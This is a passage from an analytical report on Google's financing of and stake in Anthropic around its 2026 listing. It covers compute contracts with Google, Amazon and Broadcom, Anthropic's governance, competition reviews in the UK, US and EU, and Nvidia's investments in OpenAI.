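The financing is therefore least reliable when Anthropic would need it most. After a bad year, Google could hold back money that would help Anthropic cover the minimum payments it would still owe to Google's cloud business. Amazon's offer instead releases up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones, so the money should arrive at about the same time as the bills.

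### Google's purchase at the listing

Google also held an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. It gave Google no discount, but guaranteed it an allocation in an offering where other buyers might get fewer shares than they asked for. Anthropic reported no exercise of the option in its November 2 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

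Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic received about $10 billion in cash from Google's share purchase when the offering closed on November 20. The purchase was part of a $26.0 billion private sale of nonvoting Class N shares to seven chip and cloud companies. The other six were Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven paid $83 a share, the same price as the public.

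At that price, $10 billion buys about 120 million shares, or 0.9% of the company, roughly a third of what the same sum bought in the spring. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed the next day at $88.91, so Google was up about 7% on the purchase.

The $10 billion Google spent on the shares reduced the further financing from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the total that Google had agreed to provide did not change. Anthropic benefited because it now has the cash and no longer has to reach a revenue target to get it.

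Google put about $30 billion into Anthropic during 2026, but its percentage stake after the year's fundraising was slightly smaller than in 2025 because Anthropic issued so many new shares to other investors. At the listing price, Google's 1.77 billion shares were worth about $147 billion, less than a tenth of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Fortune gave for Anthropic. Google's 13.4% stake is a share of only the stock outstanding after the offering, while the valuation presumably also includes shares that employees and noteholders can still receive.

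### A cap that the investor can waive

Google's contract limits its stake in Anthropic to 14.99%, and Amazon's limits its stake to 12%. According to the prospectus, each investor can waive its own cap, although press reports from 2025 and June 2026 described Google's as a hard cap of 15%. The caps therefore can't protect Anthropic from a shareholder that wants a larger stake, but they do prevent a conversion from pushing an investor above its limit against its wishes. An investor might want that protection to avoid closer scrutiny from competition authorities.

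When a purchase or conversion would take the investor over the cap, the investor holds the excess as an interest-free loan. For example, if Google held 14.5% and provided $10 billion, enough for another 0.9%, it could take 0.49% in shares for about $5.4 billion. The remaining $4.6 billion would be an interest-free loan until Google could convert it without exceeding the cap. Google's purchase at the listing had a clause of this kind, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

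Amazon chose not to waive its cap for Anthropic's listing, but its unconverted notes give it the economic interest of a much larger shareholder, because they rise in value along with the shares. It owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares after the listing, which is above 12%, so its contract presumably counts shares on a broader basis. Lichtenberg calculated that full conversion of the notes would lift Amazon to 23.6% of the company, adding shares worth about $128 billion at the listing price.

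### What Anthropic owes for capacity

Anthropic's first public filing, in October 2026, listed its minimum spending with Google as about $114.5 billion. The amended filing of November 2 raised the minimum to $121.3 billion for April 2026 to July 2033. Sean describes the contract as a hosting deal that the companies signed in March and kept amending through October. The minimum allows for some adjustments and exceptions, but Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

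Spread evenly, the minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year. That is about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so the same payments would take up nearly a quarter of it. Losing this contract would be a setback for Google, but it could ruin Anthropic unless the company found replacement chips quickly.

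An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not determine whether that figure and the one in the prospectus cover the same agreements. One may measure planned spending and the other promised spending, which can be far lower.

Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. The range is wide because the bill depends on how much capacity the providers deliver, how they deploy it, and what it costs by then. Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments, which totaled $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing.

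Anthropic's largest TPU contracts are leases with Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts $161.2 billion of these five-year leases for TPU systems in the prospectus. That averages about $32 billion a year, nearly twice the minimum payments to Google.

Since March 31, 2026, Anthropic has been able to pay some of this rent with its $42 billion of Broadcom notes, but it can never draw the money as cash. If the notes apply to all the leases Parekh counted, they could cover about a quarter of the rent.

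Rijo found that the usual 9% interest rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. These rates are expensive compared with the interest-free notes that Google and Amazon accept, but Google and Amazon have a claim on Anthropic's shares, while an ordinary lender gets only interest. Broadcom separately became a shareholder by buying about $1 billion of stock on November 20.

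Google gains from the arrangement because Broadcom supplies more TPUs that Google doesn't have to finance. Google's earnings on each leased system are unknown because Anthropic's published contracts black out the prices per pod (a large group of linked chips).

Google may also have promised to back lease payments at five of Anthropic's American data centres as part of a $35 billion financing arrangement. This claim comes from AskFuzz, an automated news summary and therefore a weak source. Such a guarantee would give Google a further reason to keep Anthropic in business, because Google would have to pay some of the landlords if the rent stopped.

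### Could Anthropic manage without Google?

Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX's AI unit. Its minimum commitments to the three largest cloud providers, which Sean took from the amended filing, show how it has divided its cloud spending:

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
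| Period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Yearly average | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| When Anthropic can leave | After a serious breach that Google fails to correct | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct | After a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |

On these figures, Google is the largest of three substantial suppliers, with 44% of the cloud minimums and about 14% of everything Anthropic has committed to buy, so the mix of suppliers looks reasonably balanced. Google matters more when the commitments are counted by chip design. The minimum payments to Google and the Broadcom leases total $282.5 billion, just under a third of Anthropic's commitments. This may slightly overstate the role of TPUs, because Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia chips and Anthropic has not disclosed the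 split.

The additional TPU capacity would raise the share to about 40%. A design flaw in a new generation of TPUs, or a shortage of their parts, would disrupt Anthropic's supply from both Google and Broadcom. Buying from two companies therefore protects Anthropic less than it appears to.

Amazon is the most credible alternative, because its chips already run Claude and it has even more money at risk. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon invested $8.0 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Two share purchases in 2026 brought its total to about $18 billion. Amazon valued its position at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

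When its older loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements, a practice known as set-off. If Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion and Amazon owed Anthropic $1.5 billion for its use of Claude, Amazon could pay just $500 million. Google does not appear to have this right, which reduces a lender's exposure to a default.

Amazon also competes with Anthropic, through its Nova models, so moving work from Google to Amazon would still leave Anthropic relying on a competitor. Having two such suppliers is still better than having one, because Anthropic could take new work to Amazon if Google offered poor terms on its next contract. Amazon's shareholding gives it good reason to want that work.

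### Who decides at Anthropic

Google has almost no formal power over Anthropic. Even if its shares carried ordinary votes, they would give it little control, because the company's founders and a trust have the power to choose the board.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. If every Class N share could vote alongside the Class A shares, Google's 13.4% of the stock would carry about 6.7% of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote all other stockholders combined.

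The general vote fills only three of the board's seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help balance profit against its public purpose, elects the other four through a special class of shares. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. An investor couldn't change the board's majority by buying shares and would have to persuade the trustees.

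Selling Google's stake to a buyer who could vote the shares wouldn't change this. The new votes would dilute only those of other Class A holders, and the founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote.

These rules cover votes and board seats but do not reduce what Anthropic owes under its supply contracts. The trust's four directors could oppose a new deal with Google, but they could not cancel the existing one without paying for it. Even a lab with independent votes can therefore have very little choice about where its money goes for the next seven years.

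Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google can therefore see what some customers pay for Claude while also trying to sell them Gemini.

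Anthropic also warned that cloud providers might prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, including competitors they have invested in. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to cover everything that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that Google has done either. But it does show that Anthropic knows of no contract term that completely rules this out.

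How much influence these advantages give Google depends largely on how much Anthropic needs its goodwill, and the listing reduced that need. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expects to net about $117 billion from the share sales. That makes about $249 billion, against $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following twelve months. Google's remaining $10 billion of financing equals about 4% of that total, so a threat to withhold it would put little pressure on Anthropic.

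Even with $249 billion in the bank, Anthropic would have to wait if Google delivered a large block of TPUs six months late, because no other supplier could replace them at short notice. The minimum commitment offers some protection, because Anthropic pays as Google delivers, so Google loses revenue on any delay. How much protection it offers depends on the penalties for late delivery and on whether Google has a more profitable use for the chips.

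Google's shareholding gives it a financial reason not to harm Anthropic. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price from the listing level would cost Google $14.7 billion on paper, more than its cloud business's third-quarter operating profit of $11.1 billion. Damaging Claude would therefore be worthwhile only if Google expected a very large gain for Gemini. But if Google's executives thought Gemini's lead in AI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a loss of that size might not stop them.

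The public record contains no example of Google using a contract to change a decision at Anthropic. Zinner makes the same point about suppliers' contractual rights in general. A lab might also change its plans without being asked, to keep its supplier happy, and that would not appear in a prospectus.

### TPUs for Anthropic's rivals

Google has been supplying TPUs to companies beyond the labs in which it owns shares. If it wanted to use the chips to hold back competitors, it would probably keep them for Gemini and perhaps for those labs. *OpenAI拟采购谷歌TPU芯片，英伟达主导地位遭受挑战* (龙), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists Apple and the trading firm Citadel Securities among the companies that have rented TPUs. Google's direct sales to other data-centre operators started with smaller ones such as Fluidstack.

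On October 27, 2026, Oracle announced that it would offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, which will make it the first major cloud provider outside Google to do so. The same day, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs as well. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and the financial terms were unknown. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, according to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026) by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

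The story has some independent support, because OpenAI had advertised for an engineer to lead the work of making its most advanced models run well on TPUs, for both training and inference. A year earlier, it had said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The advert suggests that the work is at an early stage, so it may be some time before OpenAI depends on them for anything important.

Google appears willing to sell TPUs to OpenAI, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to deny its rivals computing power. OpenAI competes with both Gemini and Claude, and Google would receive all of any benefit to Gemini from refusing the sale, plus 13.4% of any benefit to Anthropic. Its apparent willingness to sell suggests that it expects to earn more from the chips. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Alphabet called sales of TPU systems a meaningful contributor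 to that growth, so refusing to sell to rivals would now cost Google substantial revenue.

Google may also sell TPUs to OpenAI because refusing would lose it the sale without doing much harm to ChatGPT. OpenAI can buy chips from Nvidia and AMD, and it has designed one of its own with Broadcom. Anthropic has committed far more of its spending to TPUs and would find them harder to replace, so Google's treatment of OpenAI is only partial evidence of how it would treat Anthropic.

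Google can decide how to divide the TPUs in its own data centres, and management has said that Google's own frontier work comes first. It can't reallocate chips that it has sold to Oracle or OpenAI and delivered to their buildings, so each outright sale reduces the share of TPUs that Google could later take back for Gemini. Anthropic's Broadcom leases may also be less exposed to reallocation than its Google Cloud contract, as long as the machines are in data centres that Google doesn't run.

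More buyers will also compete for the same chips. Oracle's TPU service starts in 2027, and any large deliveries to OpenAI could easily overlap with the additional capacity Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031. If TPUs are scarce in those years, Google will have to choose between its own Gemini team and two rivals, Anthropic, in which it owns shares, and OpenAI, in which it owns none.

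## How authorities reviewed Google's stake in Anthropic

British and American authorities examined Google's stake in Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, before the two companies signed their largest chip contracts. They did not make Google sell shares or change a contract, nor did they rule that the stake was harmless. The British authority concluded that it had no power to investigate. An American judge found that Google's investments had too little to do with the case before the court, and the staff of a US agency published a report but did not try to settle whether the stake was harmful.

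### Britain's test of material influence

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, learned in April 2024 that Google had a side letter with Anthropic (a separate agreement that adds terms to the main contracts). The CMA was looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic at the time. Google and Anthropic had first signed a side letter in October 2022. The letter gave Google the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, along with other rights that the CMA later redacted. The CMA invited comments in July, opened its inquiry on October 24 and announced its decision on November 19, according to the timetable in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). It published its full reasoning in December in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

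Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can investigate a deal as a merger only if three conditions hold:

1. The two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", meaning that they have come under common ownership or control.
2. The target's UK turnover exceeds a set amount (£70 million in 2024), or the two businesses together supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK.
3. If the deal is already complete, no more than four months have passed since completion or since the main facts came out, whichever is later.

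British law recognises three levels of control. An investor with most of the votes has outright control, and one with fewer votes can have control in practice if the other shareholders rarely turn up to oppose it. The lowest level is material influence, which means the investor can materially affect how the target runs its business, including its strategy and its ability to set and reach commercial goals. No fixed percentage of shares or votes defines this level, so the CMA weighs several possible sources of influence together.

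The CMA first looks at the investor's shareholding. An investor with more than 25% of the votes can block special resolutions, the major decisions that need a three-quarters majority, and a smaller holder may be able to do the same if few others vote. The CMA then looks at board seats. Finally, it considers commercial dependence, such as reliance on the investor for supplies, advice or money. For example, a lender might threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower drops a plan. The CMA can also consider whether the investor has influence without asking for anything, because the company avoids some strategies that it expects to cause conflict with the investor.

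### The evidence on Google

Google had no voting rights in Anthropic and no right to appoint a director. Its convertible notes could turn only into more non-voting shares. Anthropic also told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust worked at Google or had worked there before.

The CMA accepted that consultation rights, the remaining issue, could in principle help an investor influence a company's policy. But other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also considered whether Anthropic might give Google's advice extra weight because of Google's AI expertise, and noted that Amazon and several other shareholders also had such expertise. It found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google when setting its commercial policy.

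Other investors limit Google's influence only when they disagree with Google. Amazon and Google, for example, both earn fees when customers buy Claude through their clouds. If Anthropic considered selling more of its services directly, both would have reason to advise against it, and Amazon's consultation rights would add to the pressure from Google.

The CMA had said in an earlier decision about Microsoft and the French lab Mistral that a contract to supply compute to a lab or distribute its models could give the other company material influence if the lab came to depend on it. The law firm Weil observed that the CMA used the same framework for Google and paid particular attention to the contracts not being exclusive. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider in 2023. Anthropic also sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors, and no contract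 required it to get Google's consent before acting.

The CMA read a large number of internal documents from both companies. They showed plenty of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical and concerned running the compute and distribution agreements. The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, so the first condition was not met. Anthropic's UK turnover was also below the threshold. The CMA did not decide whether the two companies together supplied a quarter of any product, though it noted that they offered two of the leading AI models.

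The CMA therefore never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition. It would have done so only after finding that the partnership counted as a merger.

### Would the answer be the same today?

The CMA decided only that it had no jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form", and the partnership has changed a great deal since. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is now larger than its commitment to Amazon, and close to a third of Anthropic's commitments now depend on Google's chip design. This dependence is much closer to the kind the CMA described in the Mistral decision.

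Other changes weaken the case for a finding of influence. Anthropic has raised enough cash from its listing that a threat by Google to withhold money would be much weaker than in 2024, and Anthropic still has several chip suppliers. Because Google has no votes or board seat, the CMA would probably have to base any finding of influence on Google's supply of TPUs alone. It would need evidence that Anthropic had changed its plans, or would change them, to keep that supply.

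Turnover would no longer be an obstacle. Parliament raised the threshold to £100 million with effect from January 2025, but Anthropic's recent revenue is about $68 billion a year, and it would exceed the threshold by earning only about 0.2% of that in the UK. The deadline could be a bigger problem, because more than four months have passed since the spring 2026 deal became public. The CMA might therefore have to rely on the shares that Google bought on November 20, and explain how a purchase of just 0.9% of the company made the difference.

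### The US proposal to make Google sell

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search text advertising. It had done so through contracts that made it the default search engine for Apple, phone makers and others. The case did not concern Anthropic, but people had begun asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and the Justice Department and the states that sued alongside it worried that Google would extend its dominance to AI.

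On November 20, 2024, the US Justice Department and a group of states proposed banning Google from owning or acquiring any interest in a search rival, a search distributor or a competing AI product that answers users' queries. The ban would have required Google to sell its Anthropic shares.

Anthropic objected in February 2025 to a forced sale of Google's stake. The law firm Mintz (2025) quoted Anthropic's argument that a forced sale would depress its market value and damage its ability to develop new products, which would strengthen its much larger rivals. According to Reuters journalist Godoy, Anthropic told the court that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft would benefit.

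This argument has some merit, because buyers who know that an owner has to sell will offer less, and a lower share price makes later fundraising more expensive. For example, a lab worth $60 billion that wants to raise $5 billion has to give new investors about 7.7% of the company. If a forced sale cuts its value to $50 billion, it has to give them 9.1% to raise the same amount.

In hindsight, though, Anthropic could probably have coped with a sale of Google's 14% stake. Fifteen months later, investors put $65 billion into the company in a single round, so someone would probably have bought the stake. A sale might have made Google less willing to supply Anthropic with chips, but Google now seems ready to sell them to OpenAI without owning a stake in it.

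The government dropped the proposed ban on March 7, 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) said that evidence gathered for the remedies trial showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) named Anthropic among the investments Google could keep.

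### Advance notice instead of a sale

Instead of the ban, the government asked that Google give it notice of future deals. Google would have had to report any plan to acquire an interest in a company that competed with it in search or search text ads, or that controlled a generative AI product. It would also have had to report plans to form or expand partnerships with such companies. For each deal, Google would have had to supply the information that US law requires for large mergers, then wait 30 days before completing it. Deals that already required a merger filing would have been exempt.

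Anthropic also opposed this duty, saying it would create a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). A 30-day wait seems minor for a deal worth billions, and companies accept similar delays in ordinary mergers. It could matter more in a crowded funding round, where a lab might prefer an investor who can pay at once. Google might have worried less about the delay than about giving the government an early chance to object.

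Anthropic asked to submit written testimony from Tom Brown, one of its co-founders, and a "friend-of-the-court" brief, a filing from someone who is not a party to the case. The Justice Department accepted the brief but opposed the testimony, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. In April 2025 Mehta denied Anthropic's request to provide input during the remedies phase (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). Anthropic still filed its objections to the notice duty the following month.

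Mehta rejected the notice duty on September 2, 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). An antitrust remedy has to fit the violation, which here consisted of exclusive distribution contracts. The court had not found that Google made any anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture. Requiring notice of investments would be an attempt to prevent future offences unrelated to the ones Google had committed, which a court cannot do. Mehta also cited the 2002 Microsoft case, in which another judge rejected a broader duty to report investments for much the same reason.

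Mehta did not need to decide whether Google's stakes in AI labs affect competition, so his reasoning offers little guidance on that question. He took the threat to AI competition seriously elsewhere in the ruling, barring Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its Gemini app and ordering it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

In spring 2026, Google bought $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares and expanded the two companies' compute partnership. The proposed duty to give the government 30 days' warning would almost certainly have covered both parts of the deal. Without that duty, the government had no right to such warning, because ordinary US merger law did not require a filing for the shares.

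Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025, and both sides appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026, according to PPC Land, and the Justice Department and a group of states followed in February (Bloomberg Government's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026)). In its own appeal, the government challenges only Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement and does not seek to revive the notice duty (US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026)). The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed that brief in October. Unless the court sends the whole question of remedies back to Mehta, the search case will not affect Google's AI investments.

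### What FTC staff found in the contracts

The FTC studied Google's stake without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions about their business. The agency used this power in January 2024 to study three partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. The staff report draws on information the companies supplied up to September 2024.

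Google's partnership was the smallest of the three. Public reports at the time put its investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion, compared with Amazon's $8 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft's $13.75 billion in OpenAI. The report shows what such contracts can contain, but staff combined or anonymised much of what they found to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell whether a particular term applied to Google.

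Staff found that the cloud companies had obtained several kinds of rights, which varied from one partnership to another:

- **Ownership and revenue.** The cloud companies received significant equity and some rights to share in revenue. The agreements also left open the possibility that they might one day buy the labs outright.
- **Consultation, control and exclusivity.** Some agreements gave the cloud company a board seat, a right of consultation, or exclusive or preferential treatment.
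- **Spending back with the investor.** The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it might reduce how much the cloud company stood to lose.
- **Information and resources.** Labs could get computing power at a discount. Cloud companies could get access to intellectual property, financial results and data on how models performed. Some partners could place engineers in each other's companies, share training data or design chips together.

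Staff identified three risks to competition. A cloud company might limit the computing power available to labs other than its partner, and the partnerships could also make it harder for others to hire skilled engineers. Labs might find it expensive to change provider because their contracts restricted them or they had built their systems around one company's technology. A cloud company might also use a lab's confidential information to improve its own competing products.

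The CMA found the frequent technical contact between Google and Anthropic reassuring, because engineers who discuss how to run Claude on Google's chips are not telling Anthropic what strategy to follow. But Google could still learn something from those conversations about how Anthropic builds its models. A barrier between the engineers who support Claude and those who work on Gemini could therefore be justified even if the CMA is right that Google has no influence over Anthropic.

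The FTC's commissioners disagreed about what conclusions the report supported. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in an FTC press release that it showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the report but dissented from its section on risks (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He argued that a quick study of only three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He also wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from taking control of AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

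In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared Ferguson's objections to that section. She thought the rest improved public understanding of the partnerships and suggested that future work could look at whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers lead to restrictions on speech.

Ferguson had a point about the evidence, because staff did not set out to measure the partnerships' effect on competition. The three risks are therefore still hypotheses, though reasonable ones, since each follows from terms that staff had read. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the report came out. In August 2025, *Cloud and Competition Policy*, by the law firm Troutman, still described the report's significance as uncertain.

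### Which rules cover a 14% stake without votes

The reviews of 2024 and 2025 used only some of the rules that could apply to a stake like Google's, for example where a supplier owns 14% of a lab in non-voting shares, has no board seat, and holds a contract worth more than $100 billion to supply the lab with computing power.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach this stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton Act, section 7 (US) | Any purchase of stock that may substantially lessen competition | Yes, but the government must prove the likely harm |
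| Clayton Act, section 8 (US) | Shared directors or officers at competing companies | No, unless the supplier gets a representative on the board |
| Merger filing (US) | Purchases of voting shares or assets above a set value | No |
| Enterprise Act (UK) | Deals that give at least material influence | Possibly, if the lab depends heavily on the supplier |
| Merger Regulation (EU) | Deals that give lasting decisive influence | Almost certainly not |
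| Competition Act (Germany) | 25% of capital or votes, or a smaller stake that gives material competitive influence | Possibly, depending on the rights attached |

Section 7 of the Clayton Act has the widest reach. It prohibits a company from buying "any part" of another company's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. It applies to stakes of any size, including shares without voting rights.

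The most relevant precedent is the US government's case against the chemical company du Pont over its stake in General Motors. Du Pont bought 23% of the carmaker between 1917 and 1919 and became its main supplier of finishes and fabrics, as du Pont's treasurer had predicted. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake violated section 7 of the Clayton Act because it had given du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. A lower court let du Pont keep the shares but transferred most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected this solution in 1961 because those shareholders would still gain if General Motors favoured du Pont, and it ordered du Pont to sell the shares. In its appeal in the Google search case, the Justice Department relies heavily on the 1961 decision to argue that courts have a duty to restore competition.

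A later case dealt more directly with non-voting shares. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, owned half of each of two competing dairies and had given up its votes in one of them. In 2005 a federal appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, holding that a partial owner can reduce competition even without controlling the company.

Section 7 exempts investors who buy stock "solely for investment" and do not use it to reduce competition. Google could point to its lack of voting rights. The government could answer that Google also had consultation rights, sold a competing model, and agreed to supply compute in the same deal as its 2026 share purchase. The government would also want to know whether Google was the cloud company whose internal documents listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons, because that reasoning resembles the du Pont treasurer's.

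Even without the exemption, the government would have a difficult case. Du Pont supplied about two-thirds of General Motors' finishes, while Google's chips account for less than a third of Anthropic's existing commitments. A claim that the stake weakens competition between Gemini and Claude looks more promising, but a 14% stake has only a small effect, and the government would need evidence of actual prices and customer switching to show that the effect was substantial. The government could still sue years from now, as it sued du Pont three decades after the company bought its General Motors stock.

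The supply contract would need a separate analysis because Section 7 covers purchases of stock and assets. The Sherman Act covers contracts that shut out competitors, including those in the search case. A contract that leaves Anthropic free to buy from others is much harder to challenge under that Act than one that makes Google its only supplier.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions when their competing sales are small. The ban also covers a company that sends different people to represent it on two competing boards. In January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies should not be able to avoid section 8 by appointing board observers. Google has neither a director nor an observer at Anthropic, so the section doesn't apply. If Google obtained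 a board seat, the appointment would be very hard to defend because Gemini competes with Claude.

US filing rules depend heavily on whether shares carry votes. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, buyers must notify the government before they acquire voting securities or assets worth more than a threshold that changes every year and was $126.4 million in 2025. Google's $10 billion purchase in spring 2026 was far above that amount, but it needed no filing because the shares did not let Google vote for directors. If Google later sold a large enough block, the shares would generally become voting shares, and the buyer might have to file. Investors can also skip the filing for voting stakes of up to 10% that they hold solely as an investment, but the FTC has long treated competing with the company as a sign that the investor has some other purpose.

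The filing rules only determine which deals companies must report to the government in advance. The government can still challenge an unreported purchase under section 7, but it may learn of the deal from the press, after the investor has paid and the companies have begun to rely on each other.

The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if it gives the investor lasting control, which EU law defines as the ability to exercise decisive influence. An investor usually gets this from a majority of votes or from vetoes over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments. The Commission's guidance says a supplier can also gain control through a very important long-term supply contract or loan, if it has other links to the customer, such as shares. Google has such a supply contract with Anthropic, has lent it money and owns shares in it. But the supplier must also be able to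 determine the customer's strategy, and Anthropic's founders and trust, who choose its board, don't answer to Google.

The EU and British tests have led to different outcomes before. In 2007 the Commission blocked the airline Ryanair from taking over its rival Aer Lingus, but it could not make Ryanair sell the shares it had already bought, because a stake of 25% to 30% did not give Ryanair control. The British authorities could act on the same stake because it gave Ryanair material influence, and in 2013 they ordered Ryanair to cut it to 5%.

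Germany's rules have a lower threshold than the EU's. The Federal Cartel Office can review any purchase that takes an investor to 25% of a company's capital or votes, so a non-voting stake of that size would qualify. Below 25%, it can review a link that gives one company material competitive influence over another. In 2008 it prohibited the Austrian group A-TEC from holding 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie, a stake almost the same size as Google's. But A-TEC's shares carried votes, and it could expect to block major decisions because few other shareholders attended meetings.

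Google would have to get comparable influence from something other than votes, such as its right to consult Anthropic's managers. The supply contract could strengthen that influence but probably couldn't create it, because German law requires a link through ownership or company law as well as economic dependence. The target must also do enough business in Germany. In 2023 the Cartel Office decided that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not need its approval, because OpenAI had too little activity in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence. Anthropic, at its current size, would be unlikely to escape review on that ground.

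## Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell similar products to many of the same customers. It has less reason than Google to hold either lab back, because its own Nemotron models barely compete with theirs. Most criticism of its investments is that the labs spend the money on computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. It is hard to tell how many of those chips they would have bought without the investments.

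### From a letter of intent to a share purchase

OpenAI (2025) announced the first version of its deal with Nvidia on September 22, 2025. OpenAI planned to build data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". Nvidia (2025) published the same terms. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

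The agreement was a letter of intent, which is usually not binding. In November 2025 Nvidia warned shareholders in a quarterly filing that it might not complete the investment. By early 2026 the plan had become a purchase of $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Amazon and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, invested in the same funding round, which valued OpenAI at about $850 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion therefore bought roughly 3.5% of the company.

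Under the letter, Nvidia would have paid about $10 billion per gigawatt, and only as OpenAI installed the machines. If OpenAI had stopped after two gigawatts, Nvidia would have invested $20 billion and sold two gigawatts of systems. Under the share purchase, OpenAI can spend the $30 billion on salaries or on another company's chips. Nvidia gave up its influence over how OpenAI uses the money but reduced its maximum loss on the shares by $70 billion.

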